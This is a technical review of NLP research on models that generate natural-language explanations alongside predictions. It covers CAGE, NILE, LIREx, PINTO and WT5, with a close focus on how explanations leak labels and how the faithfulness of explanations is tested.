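Explaining first slightly lowered accuracy on e-SNLI, but a year later Rajani and colleagues reported a large gain from it on commonsense questions. In their system, CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations), one language model writes an explanation and a second model answers the question with that explanation as extra input. CAGE answered 72.6% of the development questions correctly, compared with 63.8% for the second model alone. The gain disappeared on a harder version of the same dataset, and later studies of the design have had mixed results.

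### The questions and their explanations

The questions come from *CommonsenseQA*, a dataset by Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018). They picked a concept from ConceptNet, the database of everyday facts, along with three others that have the same relation to it. For "river", these were "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". Crowd workers then wrote three questions about rivers, each with a different one of the three as its only right answer. For example, "bridge" is the answer to a question about where to stand on a river to see falling water without getting wet. The workers also added two more wrong answers to each question, one from ConceptNet and one they made up.

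TAU NLP's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* lists two versions of the dataset. Version 1.0, now discontinued, has 9,500 questions with three choices each, and version 1.11 has 12,102 with five choices each. CAGE's best-known results are on version 1.0.

To collect the CoS-E explanations, Rajani and colleagues showed workers a question, its choices and the correct answer, and asked, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" Workers highlighted the relevant words in the question and then wrote an explanation based on them. Checks in the browser rejected explanations that were shorter than four words or only copied the question or a choice. The researchers also replaced explanations that merely called the answer the only correct or obvious option. Each question got one explanation, for a total of 8,560 in version 1.0 and 10,962 in version 1.11. The test questions have no explanations,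 so experiments that need human explanations at evaluation time have to use the development set.

### Two prompts

In CAGE's first phase, the researchers fine-tuned GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, to write explanations like the human ones. They tried two prompts:

| Mode | Text that GPT continues | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | *question*, *choice 1*, *choice 2*, or *choice 3*? commonsense says | none |
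| Rationalization | *question*, *choice 1*, *choice 2*, or *choice 3*? *answer* because | the gold label in training, a predicted label in use |

In the second phase, a classifier called BERT answers the question. For each of the three choices, it reads the question, GPT's explanation and that choice as one text, and gives the text a score. The explanation is the same in all three texts, so it can only help by making one choice fit better than the others. BERT uses explanations written by GPT in both training and evaluation.

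Only the reasoning prompt fits this pipeline. GPT can continue "commonsense says" before any model has answered the question, so BERT can use the result as evidence. The "because" prompt requires an answer first. If that answer is BERT's own guess, GPT generates a justification for that guess, which gives BERT little new information. If it is the gold label, the explanation leaks the correct answer to BERT.

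Even a reasoning explanation isn't strictly new evidence, because GPT produces it from the same question and choices that BERT sees. But GPT can add knowledge from its pretraining, such as the fact that people carry food in backpacks.

The two prompts often produced nearly identical explanations. For a question about where someone packed food for a long hike, GPT generated "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies" in reasoning mode and "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies" in rationalization mode. Sometimes the label didn't help. For the question "You can do knitting to get the feeling of what?", the reasoning was "knitting is the only thing that is relaxing", while the rationalization just repeated the question.

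### What CAGE gained

| Explanations given to BERT | v1.0 development | v1.0 test | v1.11 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | – | 56.7% |
| Human, in training only | 65.5% | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| Generated (CAGE reasoning), in training and evaluation | 72.6% | 64.7% | 55.7% |

The paper's headline result is that CAGE scored 64.7% on the version 1.0 test set, 10 points above the previous state of the art, a GPT model without explanations that scored 54.8%. CAGE answers with BERT, so some of the gain may come from the change of classifier. There is no result for BERT alone on that test set, but on the development set the explanations added 8.8 points to BERT's score. If training on human explanations helped as much on the test set as on the development set (1.7 points), BERT alone would have scored about 58.5% on the test set, and the generated explanations would have added about six points.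 This estimate is rough because a difference of 1.7 points on 950 questions could easily be chance.

Rajani and colleagues also write that rationalization beats the best earlier model by 6%, but none of their tables gives an accuracy for rationalization. They also give "approximately 6%" as the gain from using human explanations in training only, which a table reports as 60.2% against 54.8%. Perhaps both statements refer to the same result. A BERT model that trains with explanations but answers without them could pass its answer to GPT to rationalize, making the whole system predict-then-explain. In that case, the gain would come from BERT's training, not from the rationalizations. Either way, the 6% is not evidence that label-conditioned explanations improve accuracy.

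On version 1.11, CAGE scored one point lower than BERT alone, which shows that the explanations no longer produced a gain as large as the one on version 1.0. The drop doesn't show that they did harm, because it amounts to only around 11 answers on a test set of about 1,140 questions.

The researchers were surprised, because the explanations looked fine. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, GPT generated the explanation that a "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens", but BERT still failed to pick the correct choice, "dresser drawers". They concluded that adding an explanation to the input does not make BERT use it well, and that BERT may need more explicit guidance towards the relevant part.

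The extra choices probably matter too. For another question, about the main purpose of a bath, GPT generated the explanation that it is to clean yourself. That would rule out "use water", but the choices also include "cleanness" and "hygiene". An explanation that gives the right general idea is less useful when several choices share that idea, and Talmor and colleagues had asked workers to invent wrong answers that would seem plausible or related to the question. Rajani and colleagues found that on version 1.11, BERT often chose wrongly between similar choices for questions it had answered correctly with three choices.

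The explanations didn't help on other datasets either. The researchers used GPT, without further training, to write explanations for two tasks that involve predicting what happens next, and then trained BERT with them. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6% on SWAG, which uses video captions, and from 89.8% to 89.5% on Story Cloze, which uses short stories. For one story, GPT's explanation was almost word for word the correct ending.

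### Human explanations at evaluation

To test how much better explanations could improve accuracy, Rajani and colleagues also gave BERT the human explanations at evaluation. They call this an oracle, a test with help that the system could not have in real use. Accuracy on the version 1.0 development set rose to 89.8%. When BERT was given the explanation and the answer choices without the question, it still scored 84.5%, over 20 points more than with the question but no explanation.

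They called this test unfair because the writers knew the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues later got almost the same two results on these questions with T5 (90.42% with the question and 84.84% without it), so the pattern doesn't depend on BERT.

The same experiment also tested the words that workers had highlighted in the question. Giving BERT these words a second time, in place of an explanation, raised accuracy from 63.8% to 70.0%. The words add no new facts about the world, but the workers who selected them knew the answer, so the selection could hint at it. Some of the gain may instead come from emphasis, since someone who didn't know the answer might have highlighted many of the same words.

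Researchers still publish oracle results of this kind, sometimes without the warning. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) had large language models explain 840 e-SNLI pairs and gave the explanations to classifiers in training and testing. Their prompts included the gold label and an instruction not to reveal or hint at it. Explanations from GPT-4o mini raised average accuracy by 17 to 19 points for classifiers that they fine-tuned. The researchers conclude that such explanations can improve classification, but a system in real use would have no gold label to include in the prompt. The machine-written explanations lowered average accuracy on the same pairs by 7 to 16 points for large language models that they did not fine-tune.

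### Is it only leakage?

Rajani and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that explanations do more than point to the answer.

They first restricted the oracle to human explanations that share no word with any of the choices, which are 23% of the total. BERT scored 67.6%, nearly four points above the baseline. But the filter would let through the explanation that a hamburger with friends "indicates a good time", which still points to "have fun". It is also unclear which questions the 67.6% covers. If it covers only the roughly 220 questions whose explanations passed the filter, the margin of error is about six points and the baseline for those questions is unknown. If it covers the whole development set, with explanations for just 23% of the questions, a gain of four points overall would mean a gain of around 16 points on the questions with explanations. That would be impressive, although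 leakage could still explain it.

Their other evidence is that only 43% of the generated explanations include any of the answer choices, and only 21% of those include the choice that BERT went on to pick. So BERT probably wasn't simply copying a choice from the explanation. But the count again relies on exact wording, so it would miss an explanation like "knitting is the only thing that is relaxing", where the choice is "relaxation".

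CAGE's 72.6% accuracy is a fair score even if every explanation merely stated GPT's prediction, because GPT did not have the gold label at evaluation. Those predictions alone could have helped BERT, since two models that make different mistakes can do better together than either does alone. Testing whether the explanations did anything more would require giving BERT only GPT's preferred choice, with no explanation, and checking whether accuracy rose as much. The paper does not include this comparison.

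The researchers also rewrote the explanations for 50 random questions to be misleading. Accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, compared with 50% for the baseline, so BERT does rely on the explanations, and a bad one can be worse than none. The sample is small (the fall is from 30 correct answers to 15), and the initial 60% is puzzling, because BERT should have scored close to 90% if it had been reading human explanations at evaluation.

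Finally, they asked people to guess the answer from an explanation and the choices, without the question. With CAGE's explanations, people guessed the model's answer 42% of the time in either mode. With human explanations, they guessed the human's answer 52% of the time. Random guessing among the three choices would give about 33%. Human guesses can badly underestimate how much an explanation leaks to a trained model, since BERT got 84.5% from human explanations in much the same situation. BERT had the advantage of training on thousands of examples from the same writers. The people may also have been careless, since 58% of the human explanations contain the correct answer.

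### The trouble with version 1.11

The explanations for version 1.11 are known to be poor. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) cite a question about what a girl thought boys had, where the answer is "cooties" and the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". They asked people to rate 100 of the dataset's own explanations, and raters accepted only 16%, compared with 78% for e-SNLI.

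Some workers evidently pasted the same text repeatedly. Wiegreffe and Marasović found "rivers flow trough valleys" 529 times, variants of "this word is the most relevant" 522 times and "health complications" 134 times. Together, these make up about 11% of the explanations. Salesforce's researchers write in the notes to their *Commonsense Explanations (CoS-E) Dataset* that they used the raw files, "even though noisy", for all their experiments. GPT may therefore have learned from many useless explanations, which could be another reason why CAGE did poorly on version 1.11.

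Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, sorted all 1,221 development explanations by hand, according to whether they leak the answer and whether they add any background knowledge. They also trained T5 with human explanations and measured its accuracy on each group:

| Type of explanation | Share | T5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the answer, adds no knowledge | 44.80% | 96.34% |
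| Leaks the answer and adds knowledge | 6.72% | 97.56% |
| Adds knowledge without leaking | 4.83% | 71.19% |
| Neither | 43.65% | 57.97% |

Over the whole set, this model scored 78.46%, while T5 without explanations scored 57.00%. If T5 without explanations would score 57% in every group, the two leaking groups account for about 20.4 of the 21.5 points gained, or 95%. The true share could differ somewhat, because some groups may have easier questions than others. But explanations that neither leak nor inform improved accuracy by only about one point, and those that inform without leaking are too rare to change the total much.

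Sun and colleagues are more optimistic about that rare group. They report that non-leaking explanations with background knowledge improve accuracy by 47%, from 40.68% to 59.89%, even when only 5% of the training questions come with an explanation. However, their results table shows that the 40.68% comes from a model trained without explanations but given them at test time. The unfamiliar text lowered that model's accuracy on the whole set from 57.00% to 46.11%, so the comparison overstates the benefit. The group also has only 59 questions.

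Leakage can explain why bad explanations are often useful to a model. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, a 2023 evaluation, found that human explanations can improve predictions even when earlier raters had criticized their quality. For a question about where to find a cheap book, one CoS-E explanation reads "discount shop retail shop", which explains nothing but makes "discount store" an easy choice.

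### Later tests of the design

Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, studied the same design, with GPT-2 as the explainer and BERT as the predictor. In place of CoS-E they used ECQA, a later set of more detailed explanations for the five-choice questions, which also covers why the wrong choices are wrong. They varied the source of the explanations in training and testing:

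| Explanations in training | Explanations in testing | ECQA accuracy | e-SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.8% | 89.8% |
| Human | Human | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Human | Generated | 25.3% | 84.4% |
| Human, then generated | Generated | 46.0% | 86.6% |

On ECQA, a predictor trained only on human explanations did little better than random guessing (20%) when given generated ones. Further training on generated explanations raised its accuracy well above the baseline without explanations. On e-SNLI, the same step recovered only part of the accuracy lost by switching to generated explanations. Kunz and colleagues think this training teaches BERT to tell reliable from unreliable information in an explanation.

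They were puzzled by CAGE's success because they mistakenly thought it had trained on human explanations alone, and they wondered if the noise in CoS-E had helped. Rajani and colleagues used generated explanations in both training and evaluation, so the two studies agree on this point.

The gain on ECQA also depends on a weak baseline. BERT without explanations scored 33.8% in this study but 56.7% in the CAGE paper's five-choice test, so even the 46.0% it reached with explanations is well below that earlier score. Kunz and colleagues used a small version of BERT and trained it to judge each choice separately as right or wrong, which may be why it did poorly.

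Sun and colleagues used a stronger baseline, T5, and found that generated explanations lowered accuracy. They trained T5 on generated explanations for every question in version 1.11, and it scored 43.90% with generated explanations at test time, 13 points below T5 without any. The same model scored 76.74% when they gave it human explanations, although it had never trained on one. It had evidently learned to rely on explanations, and the generated ones at test time were unreliable.

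One likely cause is that the explainer was trained on the human explanations for the training questions. Its own explanations for those questions could therefore partly reproduce the human ones, including the answers. The predictor would then learn from explanations that were right more often than those for the test questions, which the explainer had not been trained on. CAGE has the same weakness, because GPT generates explanations for the questions it was fine-tuned on. A simple remedy would be to split the training questions into parts and generate the explanations for each part with an explainer that was not trained on it.

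Explanations that people rate more highly don't necessarily help the predictor either. Kunz and colleagues compared GPT-2 trained only to explain with a version trained to explain and predict labels together. On ECQA, raters judged that 28.5% of the first model's explanations gave valid reasoning, but only 10.7% of the second's. The predictor, BERT, did about equally well with both models' explanations, at 46.0% and 46.8%. The second model added new information more often, and most of that information was false. The researchers suggest that even false statements might give BERT useful hints about the other choices, but they did not test this.

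## NILE: one explanation for every possible label

ExplainThenPredict and CAGE both write one explanation per input and pass it to a predictor. Kumar and Talukdar think that the explainer in such a system has already chosen a label. Their system, NILE (Natural-language Inference over Label-specific Explanations), instead writes an explanation for every possible label and has a second model choose among them. On e-SNLI, it was nearly as accurate as a classifier that uses no explanations. But without a later fix, NILE barely used the content of the explanations, and a standard test wrongly suggested that it did.

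### The hidden prediction

The argument's premises are that an explainer trained to explain the correct label must first infer that label, and that the wording of e-SNLI explanations differs by label. If both are true, the predictor can identify the label from the wording alone. The explainer has then produced both the label, in the form of a template, and its justification, much as a predict-then-explain system would.

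The templates make it plausible that the label comes first. The explainer generates one word at a time, and opening with "Just because" or "Not all" in effect settles the label as neutral. Other templates settle it a few words later, but none leaves room for much reasoning before that.

A model that works out its answer while it writes would be evidence against this premise. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict the final answer before the model had written any reasoning. On two of the four tasks, spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, the probes' AUC was at least 0.988 for every model (0.5 is guessing). On logical deduction it was only 0.69 to 0.88. Written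 reasoning also helped most on this task, raising one model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, report a more extreme case. On a synthetic reasoning task, their probe recovered the final answer from the prompt 17.8% of the time, no better than chance, although the model got 98.7% of the answers right after reasoning. A probe can miss information that is there, but this is what we would expect if the model worked out the answer while reasoning.

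So the premise doesn't hold for written reasoning in general. It is more likely to hold for e-SNLI, where an explanation is a single sentence and Camburu and colleagues found that writing it before the label didn't improve accuracy. This is an inference from the kind of task, because neither of the 2026 studies probed an explainer trained on e-SNLI.

Han and colleagues also warn that a successful probe may only detect the words the model is about to write. Just before their model named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time and the final answer only 22.1% of the time. This warning matters less for e-SNLI if Kumar and Talukdar are right that choosing the wording amounts to choosing the label.

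The premise about wording has better support. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) describes a "nearly one-to-one correspondence" between an explanation's linguistic form and its label. Sia and colleagues also wrote pattern-matching rules, based on the known templates, to extract key terms from explanations and rewrite hypotheses with them. The rules worked better on machine-written explanations than on human ones for every label, which suggests that explainer models are even more formulaic than the people they learned from. The near-perfect accuracy of Camburu and colleagues' explanation-only classifier also supports the premise for e-SNLI, because it rules out a large share of explanations like "A woman is a person", which can support two labels.

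However, that accuracy doesn't show whether the classifier used the wording or the content, because a predictor that only needs to recognise the template might still judge what the sentence means. Swapping one entailment explanation for another in ExplainThenPredict wouldn't distinguish the two. Its predictor has no input to compare the explanation with, so it should output "entailment" whether it uses the template or the content. A better test would be to give the predictor a false statement in a familiar template, such as "A dog is a type of cat". It would output "entailment" if it uses the template, but not if it uses the content.

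Kumar and Talukdar did not run this test. They cite the contradictory explanations that Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) found in *Make Up Your Mind!*, but this is weaker support than they suggest, because two contradictory explanations can both be faithful.

Models that highlight words instead of writing sentences have a similar problem. In these models, a selector picks words from the input and a predictor sees only those words. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a "dominant selector", which makes the decision itself and then highlights whatever will lead the predictor to the same one. It also describes "Trojan explanations", which carry the label in a form that users would not expect, such as the position of the highlights. A classifier that received only the positions recovered one model's verdicts on film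 reviews 69.11% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The positions therefore contain some information about the verdict, but this result doesn't show that the predictor uses it.

### Three generators and a processor

NILE fine-tunes three copies of the language model GPT-2, each on the human explanations for a single label. Given a new pair, every copy writes an explanation supporting its own label, whether or not that label is right. In one pair, whose gold label is contradiction, a child reaches up to touch the propeller of a parked plane, and the hypothesis is that a child is playing with a ball. The entailment generator wrote "A propeller is a type of ball." The contradiction generator wrote "A child cannot touch the propeller of a plane while playing with a ball." The neutral generator wrote that just because the child is reaching for the propeller doesn't mean the child is playing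 with a ball.

A second model, the processor, takes the premise, the hypothesis and the three explanations, and gives each label a score. The highest score wins, so the system doesn't need the gold label at test time. Kumar and Talukdar built the processor on a language model called RoBERTa and tried three designs. In the simplest, called Independent, the score for each label is

score(label) = s(x, t_label)

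where x is the premise and hypothesis, t_label is the explanation for that label, and s is the same function every time.

The Aggregate design also lets a bad explanation count as evidence for the opposite label. If the entailment generator can do no better than "A dog is a cat", that suggests a contradiction. Each explanation therefore gets one score for the evidence in its favor, V₁, and another for the evidence against it, V₂:

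score(entailment) = log(exp V₁(t_entailment) + exp V₂(t_contradiction))

The score for contradiction has the same form, with entailment and contradiction swapped. The score for neutral uses only V₁, because evidence against neutral doesn't indicate which of the other two labels is right.

The third design, Append, puts all three explanations into one text. The processor can then predict the label without using them, and it mostly does. When Kumar and Talukdar deleted the explanations, its accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.2%. An Independent processor that didn't use the explanations would give all three labels the same score, so its predictions would be no better than chance.

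The processor is trained on machine-written explanations, so it avoids the mismatch that hurts predictors trained on human ones. A smaller mismatch probably remains, as in CAGE, because some explanations for the training pairs come from a model trained on those same pairs. In NILE this affects only the generator for the gold label, since the other two were not trained on that pair.

Kumar and Talukdar also trained versions of the processor on the explanations alone. These versions can't get the label by recognising a template, because all three kinds of explanation are always present. They still labelled 84.13% to 88.11% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, so the content of the explanations carries a good deal of information. Some of that information may come from the input itself, since many explanations repeat large parts of the premise and hypothesis.

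### A shortcut through the wording

When the processor also sees the premise and hypothesis, it can use each explanation only to identify which label to check, and ignore what the explanation claims. In the propeller example, the phrase "is a type of" is enough to identify an explanation for entailment. The processor can then check whether the premise entails the hypothesis, as an ordinary classifier would, and score the explanation accordingly. If it does the same for the other two labels, it will choose correctly without checking whether a propeller is a ball.

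Kumar and Talukdar's fix adds training examples that this shortcut can't handle. Suppose the score depends only on the input and on the form of the explanation, f(t):

s(x, t) = g(x, f(t))

An explanation t′ written for the same label but a different pair has the same form as t, so f(t′) = f(t), and a processor that uses only form must give both the same score. The added examples require the processor to score t above t′. For example, if a pair is labelled entailment, the entailment explanation written for it must score higher than randomly chosen entailment explanations from other pairs. The processor can only do this by using something about the explanation besides its form.

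### Swapping the explanations

To find out whether the fix worked, Kumar and Talukdar replaced each explanation with a random one for the same label, taken from another pair. They also ran a standard erasure test, which removes either the explanations or the input. All the results are for the SNLI development set:

| Processor | Normal | Explanations swapped | Explanations removed | Input removed |
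|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, without the fix | 91.6% | 88.1% | 33.8% | 69.4% |
| Aggregate, without the fix | 91.6% | 89.6% | 33.8% | 74.5% |
| Independent, with the fix | 91.3% | 35.3% | 33.8% | 46.1% |
| Aggregate, with the fix | 91.2% | 31.6% | 33.8% | 40.7% |

Without the fix, the Independent processor lost only 3.5 points of accuracy when each explanation was swapped for one about an unrelated input, as long as it was for the same label. With the fix, the same swap reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing.

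The 88.1% result is also the most direct evidence that explanations reveal their labels. The swapped sentences could show the processor only which label each one supported, not anything about the pair being classified, and little else was needed.

The erasure test suggests the opposite ranking. Removing the explanations can't distinguish the versions, because both can only guess without them. When the input is removed instead, the version without the fix keeps more of its accuracy (69.4% against 46.1%). By the usual reading, this would mean that it relies more on its explanations and is therefore more faithful.

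The usual reading is wrong because it confuses the information a text contains with the information a model uses. Both versions get their explanations from the same three generators, so the explanations contain the same amount of information about the label. With the fix, the processor has learned to check whether an explanation belongs to its input, which it cannot do when the input is removed. Without the fix, the processor can still extract some information from the explanations alone, but the swapping test shows that their content has little effect on its predictions when the input is present. Kumar and Talukdar conclude that researchers need probes designed around the shortcuts a particular task allows.

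The swapping test closely resembles the fix, which weakens it as evidence. The processor had been trained to give low scores to explanations from other pairs, and the test gave it only such explanations, so a collapse was almost guaranteed. The processor may also have learned an easy way to spot them, since an explanation from a random pair usually mentions different people and objects. It could pass the test by checking that the explanation shares some words with the input, recognising the template and then judging the input alone, without checking whether a claim such as "a propeller is a ball" is true. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that the fix leaves room for other biases. Harder negative examples, such as false explanations with the right template and words, would help.

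### What it costs

| System | What the final classifier sees | SNLI test | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post hoc | input | 91.49% | 79.29% |
| NILE without the fix | input and three explanations | 90.91–91.12% | 74.84–77.07% |
| NILE with the fix | input and three explanations | 90.73–90.91% | 72.91–72.94% |
| NILE, explanations only | three explanations | 84.13–88.11% | 54.95–61.33% |
| ExplainThenPredict, reproduced | one explanation | 86.22% | 56.11% |

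The post-hoc system is an ordinary RoBERTa classifier that predicts a label and then displays the matching explanation from NILE's generators. NILE with the fix was 0.6 to 0.8 points less accurate than this system on SNLI, which is a small loss to accept if the explanations do influence the prediction.

NILE's lead of about 4.5 points over ExplainThenPredict is weaker evidence that explaining every label helps, because ExplainThenPredict's predictor doesn't see the premise and hypothesis. The versions of NILE that see only explanations make a fairer comparison. Two of these scored lower than ExplainThenPredict (84.13% and 85.29%) and one scored higher (88.11%), so explaining every label doesn't reliably improve accuracy by itself.

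Kumar and Talukdar then applied the same models to MultiNLI without further training, and NILE with the fix scored more than six points below the post-hoc system. The fix accounts for about two to three of those points. A wider gap is roughly what one would expect from a system that depends on its explanations, because the generators do much worse on unfamiliar text. For example, the entailment explanation for one MultiNLI pair begins "oops that's how it is is is same as". NILE's explanations were still better than ExplainThenPredict's. On the first 100 MultiNLI items, among explanations that came with a correct label, raters accepted about 72% of NILE's and 47% of ExplainThenPredict's.

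Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020) object in *LIREx* that forcing a generator to defend a wrong label produces false statements, such as "A man playing the drums isn't playing a musical instrument". Instead of a label, their generator receives the hypothesis with certain words marked, which a separate model chooses for each label in turn. An ordinary classifier then predicts the label and selects the matching explanation, and a final model takes the input together with that explanation. It scored 91.87% on the SNLI test set, compared with 91.55% for the same kind of model without explanations.

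To show the harm false explanations do, they trained the final model with the selected explanation and tested it with one picked at random from the three. Accuracy fell from 91.46% to 85.58% with NILE's explanations, but only from 91.80% to 91.55% with LIREx's. They count this in LIREx's favor, but two of NILE's three explanations are supposed to support wrong labels, so a random pick is usually one that NILE's processor is designed to reject. LIREx's small drop may mean that it hardly uses explanations, since removing them altogether lowered its accuracy by only 0.8 points. LIREx also uses an ordinary classifier to select the explanation, which brings back the early prediction that NILE was meant to avoid.

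### From sensitivity to faithfulness

Readers can't tell from the explanations alone whether NILE improves on the post-hoc system. The two systems use the same generators, so whenever they predict the same label for a pair, they display the same sentence. Raters accepted about 90% of the explanations for correctly labelled SNLI items from either system. The systems differ only in whether the prediction depended on the explanation, which is why the swapping test is so important to Kumar and Talukdar's case.

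But a prediction can depend on features of an explanation that have little to do with its meaning, such as shared words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against trusting a model's explanations because of its design, and say that such claims need testing. They note that tests can disprove faithfulness far more easily than prove it, since one counterexample disproves it and a proof might have to cover every possible input. They would rather measure how faithful a method is, and for which inputs. By that standard, the swapping test rules out one shortcut for NILE with the fix, on text like SNLI's.

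Sia and colleagues propose a more direct test of meaning. They rewrite the hypothesis according to the explanation and check whether the model's new prediction follows. If a model predicts entailment for "The dog is barking at the girl" because "The dog is an animal", it should also predict entailment for "The animal is barking at the girl". They tried this on a version of e-SNLI whose premises are photos. Explanations from a generator with all three inputs scored 0.126 out of a maximum of 1, while those from generators with only one input scored between −0.245 and −0.055. The method depends on a language model to rewrite the hypothesis properly, and it assumes the explanation gives a sufficient reason for the label. It could still catch a processor that matches words and ignores their meaning.

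NILE also needs a small, fixed set of labels, because each label has its own generator and its own collection of human explanations. This is manageable for three labels but can't work for commonsense questions, where the choices change every time. Hase and colleagues' ST-RA model uses a single generator that receives the choice as part of its input, which avoids the problem. Hase and colleagues note that one version of NILE has the same structure.

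In *PINTO*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) do this without training a generator. They repeat Kumar and Talukdar's objection that a single explanation forces an "early decision", and prompt a 20-billion-parameter language model to explain each answer choice in turn. Seven worked examples per dataset are enough, and the method handles questions with two to eight choices. A much smaller model then scores each choice using the explanation for that choice.

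To discourage the smaller model from ignoring the explanations, Wang and colleagues sometimes hide them during training, or replace some of their words with random ones. The model should then be less confident, so they soften its target:

target = (1 − ε) · gold answer + ε · equal probability for every choice

If ε were 0.2 and there were five choices, the target would be 0.84 instead of 1 for the gold answer, and 0.04 for each of the others. This requirement is weaker than NILE's because the gold answer is still the most likely one in the target. Even when the explanation is missing, training rewards the model for finding the answer from the question alone.

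## Joint generation with T5: label and explanation from one model

NILE needs a separate generator for each label and another model to choose between the results. Narang and colleagues got a label and an explanation out of a single language model by adding one word to its input. Their system, WT5 (short for "Why, T5?"), was about as accurate as models that give no explanation, and on e-SNLI people accepted 90% of its explanations. It is harder to establish whether the explanation has anything to do with how the model chose the label. The model passed both tests that Wiegreffe and colleagues devised for this, but a model that merely repeated its label could pass them too.

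### One word in the input

T5 treats every task as turning one text into another. To classify the sentiment of a film review, it receives "sentiment:" followed by the review, and generates a label such as "negative". Narang and colleagues put "explain" in front of the input and extended the target output to "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". They changed nothing else about the training. Camburu and colleagues' PredictAndExplain also produced the label first, but it needed a classifier and a decoder built for the purpose.

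T5 was fine-tuned in two sizes, with 220 million and 11 billion parameters. The larger model labelled 92.3% of e-SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 91.6% for the best earlier system. On five-choice CoS-E it scored 82.7%, one percentage point below the best earlier system.

Five people judged whether the explanation in each of 100 examples supported the label the model had predicted. They accepted 90% of the model's explanations on e-SNLI and 30% on CoS-E, compared with 78% and 16% of the datasets' own explanations. Narang and colleagues don't take the model's high automatic scores as a sign that it explains better than people do. On CoS-E, the model's explanations had a BLEU score of 5.17, while ones the researchers wrote themselves scored 0.51. The researchers think the model had learned quirks of the dataset.

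Because "explain" works as a switch, the training data can mix examples that have explanations with examples that have only labels. With just 100 explanations, the model's accuracy on e-SNLI stayed about the same, and its BLEU score was still above that of Camburu and colleagues' best model. On CoS-E, neither accuracy nor BLEU fell. After seeing explanations only from e-SNLI, the model could also explain labels on MultiNLI, and raters accepted 82% of those explanations. It produced some explanations for CoS-E this way too. For example, when asked where to get a bass fiddle, it answered "music store" and explained that "A bass fiddle is an instrument."

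Learning to explain from only 100 examples is convenient, since explanations are expensive to collect. But if a model can do this with no visible effect on its labels, it may have learned mostly a style of writing. The raters couldn't have detected this, because they judged only whether the explanation fitted the label. Narang and colleagues admit that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

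### The label comes first

T5 generates text from left to right, so WT5 has already written its label when it starts the explanation. The explanation can therefore depend on the label, but not the reverse. In the notation of the first section, the model computes p(y | x) and then p(e | x, y), with the same parameters for both. This makes WT5 another predict-then-explain system. During training, the label that precedes the explanation is always the gold label.

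That creates a train-test mismatch, because in use the model has to explain its own predictions, including the wrong ones. Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025), in *Reason2Decide*, tried to remove this mismatch from T5 models that recommend care to callers of a health advice line. They start training the explainer with gold labels in its input, then gradually replace up to 90% of them with the model's own predictions.

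The change barely improved the explanations. With the 250-million-parameter T5, BLEU rose from 22.59 to 22.74, and a measure of similarity in meaning stayed the same. Prediction improved more, from 57.28 to 59.92 on macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives rare and common labels equal weight. But on a small set of biomedical questions, the explanations improved slightly and prediction didn't.

When the model predicts the wrong label, its training target is still the human or machine-written explanation of the gold label. The model then learns to argue for the gold label after being given a different one, instead of explaining its own prediction. Comparing its output with the gold explanations would reward this.

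### The joint model against a pipeline

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared a joint model like WT5 with a pipeline of two T5 models, each with 220 million parameters. The pipeline's explainer receives the input but not the label. Its predictor receives the explanation and, on CoS-E, the answer choices, but not the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues, like Kumar and Talukdar, object that such an explainer must first predict the label.

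To test how well each kind of explanation indicates the gold label, they trained one predictor on human explanations and then gave it explanations from each source:

| | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label recovered from human explanations | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| Gold label recovered from the joint model's explanations | 90.52% | 62.00% | 53.15% |
| Gold label recovered from the pipeline's explanations | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |
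| Joint model's own label accuracy | 90.81% | 64.84% | 55.61% |
| Label accuracy of T5 without explanations | 90.95% | 69.16% | 61.75% |

The pipeline has no separate row for label accuracy because whatever the predictor recovers from the explanation is the pipeline's answer.

The joint model's explanations indicate the gold label better than the pipeline's on all three datasets, by 1.4 points on e-SNLI and around eight on CoS-E. The researchers suggest that the gap on e-SNLI is small because it has about 549,000 training examples for three labels, enough for the pipeline's explainer to learn what explanations of each label look like. CoS-E v1.0 has 7,610 training examples, and its questions use 6,387 different answer choices.

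They conclude that an explainer needs to learn from labels to write good explanations. That is plausible, but besides training on labels, the joint model differs from the pipeline by conditioning its explanation on a predicted label and using the same parameters for both tasks. The comparison doesn't include a predict-then-explain system with two separate models, which would have shown whether sharing parameters matters.

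Joint training also had a cost. It made little difference to accuracy on e-SNLI, but on the two versions of CoS-E the joint model was 4.3 and 6.1 points less accurate than T5 without explanations. (Whether joint training makes a model more robust is a separate question.)

### Does the predictor need the input?

The pipeline's predictor relies on the sufficiency assumption described in the first section. It chooses between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" from the hamburger explanation, without the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that this is a different task from the original one.

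When they tested the assumption with human explanations, adding the input raised the predictor's accuracy by 1.05 points on e-SNLI, 5.58 on CoS-E v1.0 and 12.21 on v1.11.

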